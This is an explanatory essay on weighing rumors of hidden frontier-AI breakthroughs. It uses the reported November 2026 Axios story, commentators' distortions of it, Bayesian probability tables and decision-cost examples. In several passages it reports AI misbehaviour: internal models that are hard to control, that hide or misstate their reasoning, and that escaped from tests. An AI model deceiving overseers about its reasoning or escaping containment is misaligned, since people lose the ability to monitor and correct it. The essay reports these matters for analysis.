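A lab that thinks it has something extraordinary may have to tell its lawyers, its investors or a regulator before it tells the public. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic had amended its S-1 to warn that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.

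Investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so this sentence is harder to dismiss than a post on X. But lawyers tend to list risks that may never happen, to avoid leaving out one that does. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thought it might soon cross its threshold, but weak evidence that it already had. METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled is consistent with that reading.

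A lab's actions are more convincing evidence when the lab gives something up by taking them, though they can still have several explanations. When Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos in the spring, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked the company not to expand access further. The White House was apparently worried about hacking, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Someone who saw only that access had stopped growing could have attributed this to the model's danger, the government or a shortage of chips, and each explanation would have been partly right.

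### Probabilities that can change

A probability is more useful when the reader has decided in advance how news should change it. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that Lab X's model is far above the trend, and considers what might happen over the next three months.

| Over the next three months | Chance of this | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tester publishes very high scores | 25% | 80% |
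| The lab releases the model and its scores look ordinary | 35% | 5% |
| Nothing relevant appears | 40% | 21% |

Once the reader has chosen the new probabilities for good news and bad news, the probability after no news is fixed, because the average of all three, weighted by the chance of each case, must equal today's 30%. Good news contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and bad news 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175, which leaves 0.0825 of the original 0.3 for no news. Dividing that by the 0.4 chance of no news gives about 0.21. A reader who still says 30% after three quiet months is contradicting their earlier estimates, unless they have learned something else.

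### What Axios reported on November 24

On November 24, 2026, Axios published a story that many commentators treated as proof of a hidden leap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The story relied on "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". It contained several separate claims:

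- Both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones.
- Those models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.
- People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.
- Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Mills also reported that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, and that some of the insiders thought the control problem could be fixed while others wanted to stop training. These two points got much less attention.

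Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the debate was happening, because people can know about an argument at work by taking part in it. They are weaker evidence of how many employees were worried. Some of the sources were outside the companies, and Mills didn't say how many. Even 25 sources who all worked at Anthropic would equal less than 2% of the 1,334 employees who answered its August survey. Alarmed people also have more reason to call a reporter. "Many" may well be right, but it partly reflects the sources' impression of their colleagues.

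The sources are probably much weaker evidence about the models themselves than two dozen independent reports would be. A few people at a lab may see one worrying test, and hundreds may hear about it the same day. Readers don't know which sources saw the test, though the reporter may.

Some of the surprise inside the labs could also come from how much computing power their staff can use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology analyst's newsletter, compares a research run at Anthropic with a $200-a-month subscription. The run produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. Parekh estimates that a subscriber who used the whole allowance would get about 3 million in the same time. The insiders were also using an unreleased model, so "far more powerful" may describe both a better model and more computing power.

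### What commentators added

The changes began with Axios' own headline, which described employees warning of models "too powerful to ever release". The article reported that many employees didn't believe the models could be safely released, which leaves open whether better safeguards might change that.

Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) added the horror and the secrecy. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, described the sources as "dozens of employees" who were "freaking out", although some weren't employees. Marcus acknowledged that some of the story might be PR. It's notable that a critic of AI hype took the story seriously, but it also fitted Marcus's view, argued since 2022, that language models are reckless and hard to control.

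A researcher told Mills that if companies made models that were actually smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Tom's Hardware dropped the "if" in the summary line of *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* (Morales, 2026) and presented the remark as a description of unreleased models that already exist. Mills's sources did say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, so the worry about deception had some basis. But this researcher was making a prediction about stronger models.

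The biggest additions came from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Its *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) says the models are completely beyond human control. It also quotes a blogger called Chris, who claimed that Anthropic had two new models and that the next six months would bring a far larger leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The article says this isn't speculation and cites the Axios findings as support, but Mills had reported nothing about two models or the size of the next leap. A reader could easily conclude that two dozen insiders had backed Chris's claims.

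The article also passes on Andrew Curran's remark that many lab insiders Curran knows had gone quiet since June. They may have been frightened by what they saw, or they may have been following stricter rules about leaks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and companies usually tell staff to watch what they say before a stock listing. The insiders would probably have gone quiet either way, so their silence is weak evidence that they were frightened.

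Some readers made the opposite mistake. One commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) wondered whether labs could keep recycling the line "our next model is so amazing, it's unsafe to release it". Another wrongly called the story old news from September.

The marketing explanation fits this story badly. A company trying to impress investors has little reason to have its staff say that the executives are out of touch and might choose profit over safety. Parekh suggests, more plausibly, that insiders may hope to slow the industry down while governments aren't doing it. If so, they have a reason to describe the most alarming tests and skip the reassuring ones, but they could still be telling the truth about what they saw.

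### The replies and the other evidence

Neither company denied the story. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, and added that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is the most informative detail in either reply because it is specific and presumably expensive. But it is unclear whether "security" meant preventing theft of the model, preventing harm from it, or both.

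The lack of a denial is only weak evidence of a breakthrough. A company can hardly deny that some of its employees are worried, and arguing with them in public would make things worse.

Statements by named people are better support. In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered Pachocki's proposal for shared limits the day before Mills's story came out. Since the chief scientist says this openly, at least some people below him probably agree.

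The Hugging Face hack supports the claim that labs have had trouble containing some internal models, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Anthropic models escaping from tests too. These incidents don't show that nobody can contain the newest models. Anthropic's official view was much calmer than that of Mills's sources. In August, Axios reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations, but only from "very low" to "low". That estimate predates the November model.

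The best evidence for the claim about power came ten days after the story, on December 4, when Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses and overall capability scores going back to the first Claude. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. An unreleased Claude had already helped with the Riemann proof, which Mills cited.

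### Earlier alarms and a verdict

Axios had reported similar alarm among AI insiders before. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the dangers of AI and that some had quit. In August, a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. The alarm seems to have been real both times, but the labs kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and put the model on sale on September 3, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI reportedly dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, but customers could buy GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

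These are only a few cases, and most of the reporting comes from one outlet. They still suggest that fear inside a lab is a poor predictor of whether the public will get a model of similar strength, since a lab can withhold one version, add safeguards, and sell the next.

The estimates below are judgments as of early December 2026, and somebody with the same evidence could reasonably choose different numbers.

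| Claim | Estimate | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs had unreleased models stronger than any they sold | 97% | Little that is likely to happen |
| At least 100 employees across both labs doubted that those models could be safely released | 85% | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Each lab's best internal model was at least six months ahead of its best public one | 40% | Published scores for both models |
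| Neither lab will sell the public a model that strong before 2028 | 10% | A new law, an agreement between labs, or a much worse incident |
| The models had surpassed people in virtually every field | 2% | Outside tests across many professions |

The 40% is the least certain figure. Anthropic's chart shows a clear jump, but the claim covers both labs, and OpenAI has published the loss of its newest internal model, which is weaker evidence of what the finished model can do. The 10% would be higher if it referred to one particular model, since labs often train models they never release.

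### When a lab stays silent

Skeptics often ask why a lab hasn't confirmed a breakthrough if it is real. The question is fair when the lab would normally have spoken by then, but labs often have good reasons to stay silent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that publishing OpenAI's internal figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan agrees that labs rarely share this kind of data.

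Suppose a reader gives a rumor a 30% chance of being true. Suppose also that the lab has a 90% chance of saying nothing over the next month if the rumor is true and a 95% chance if it is false, since labs ignore most false rumors too. A silent month should lower the reader's estimate only to about 29%.

Silence is stronger evidence against a claimed model when a document that ought to mention the model doesn't. Suppose a reader sees a 30% chance that Anthropic has such a model, and a 70% chance that its next risk report would mention the model if it exists. If the report covers the right dates and doesn't mention the model, the reader's estimate should fall to about 11%. Before using silence as evidence, a reader should ask where the lab would have had to disclose the model, and whether the date for that disclosure has passed.

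A lab's silence doesn't count for or against a rumor. Anyone who insisted in late November that Anthropic had nothing much better than Fable 5.2, because the company hadn't confirmed a better model, was proven wrong within days.

### Waiting and deciding

Most readers don't have to judge a rumor on the day they hear it. Waiting is better when nothing depends on the answer yet and stronger evidence, such as a system card, a risk report or an outside test, is likely to arrive soon. Ten days after Mills's story, Anthropic released a chart that readers could compare with it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which may produce more evidence. If those evaluators report that Anthropic can reliably control its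 strongest models, the fears Mills reported should carry less weight.

When a decision can't wait, even a low probability that a claim is true may be enough to justify acting. Suppose a hospital hears that a model with much better hacking skills will be widely available in three months. Updating its old software now would cost $50,000, and being caught unprepared would cost $2 million. If the update would prevent that loss, it is worth doing when the chance of the loss is above 2.5%, because 0.025 × $2 million is $50,000, so the hospital can justify it without believing the rumor. The update would be useful even if the rumor were false, since ordinary criminals attack old software too.

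A student considering leaving a degree because they expect AI to do the work soon faces the opposite situation. Leaving is a major sacrifice and hard to undo, while studying for another term gives the student several more months of evidence. Leaving is therefore justified only at a much higher probability, and the claim that must be probable is one about jobs, for which a rumor about a training run is very weak evidence.

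It therefore helps to ask which part of a claim a decision depends on. After Mills's story, Marcus urged companies to take agents with internet access off the market until they had adequate safety solutions. The merits of that proposal depend on how well companies can control the agents they already sell and how much people would lose without them. Officials can investigate both questions now, without knowing whether Anthropic's November model is two or ten months ahead of the public one.
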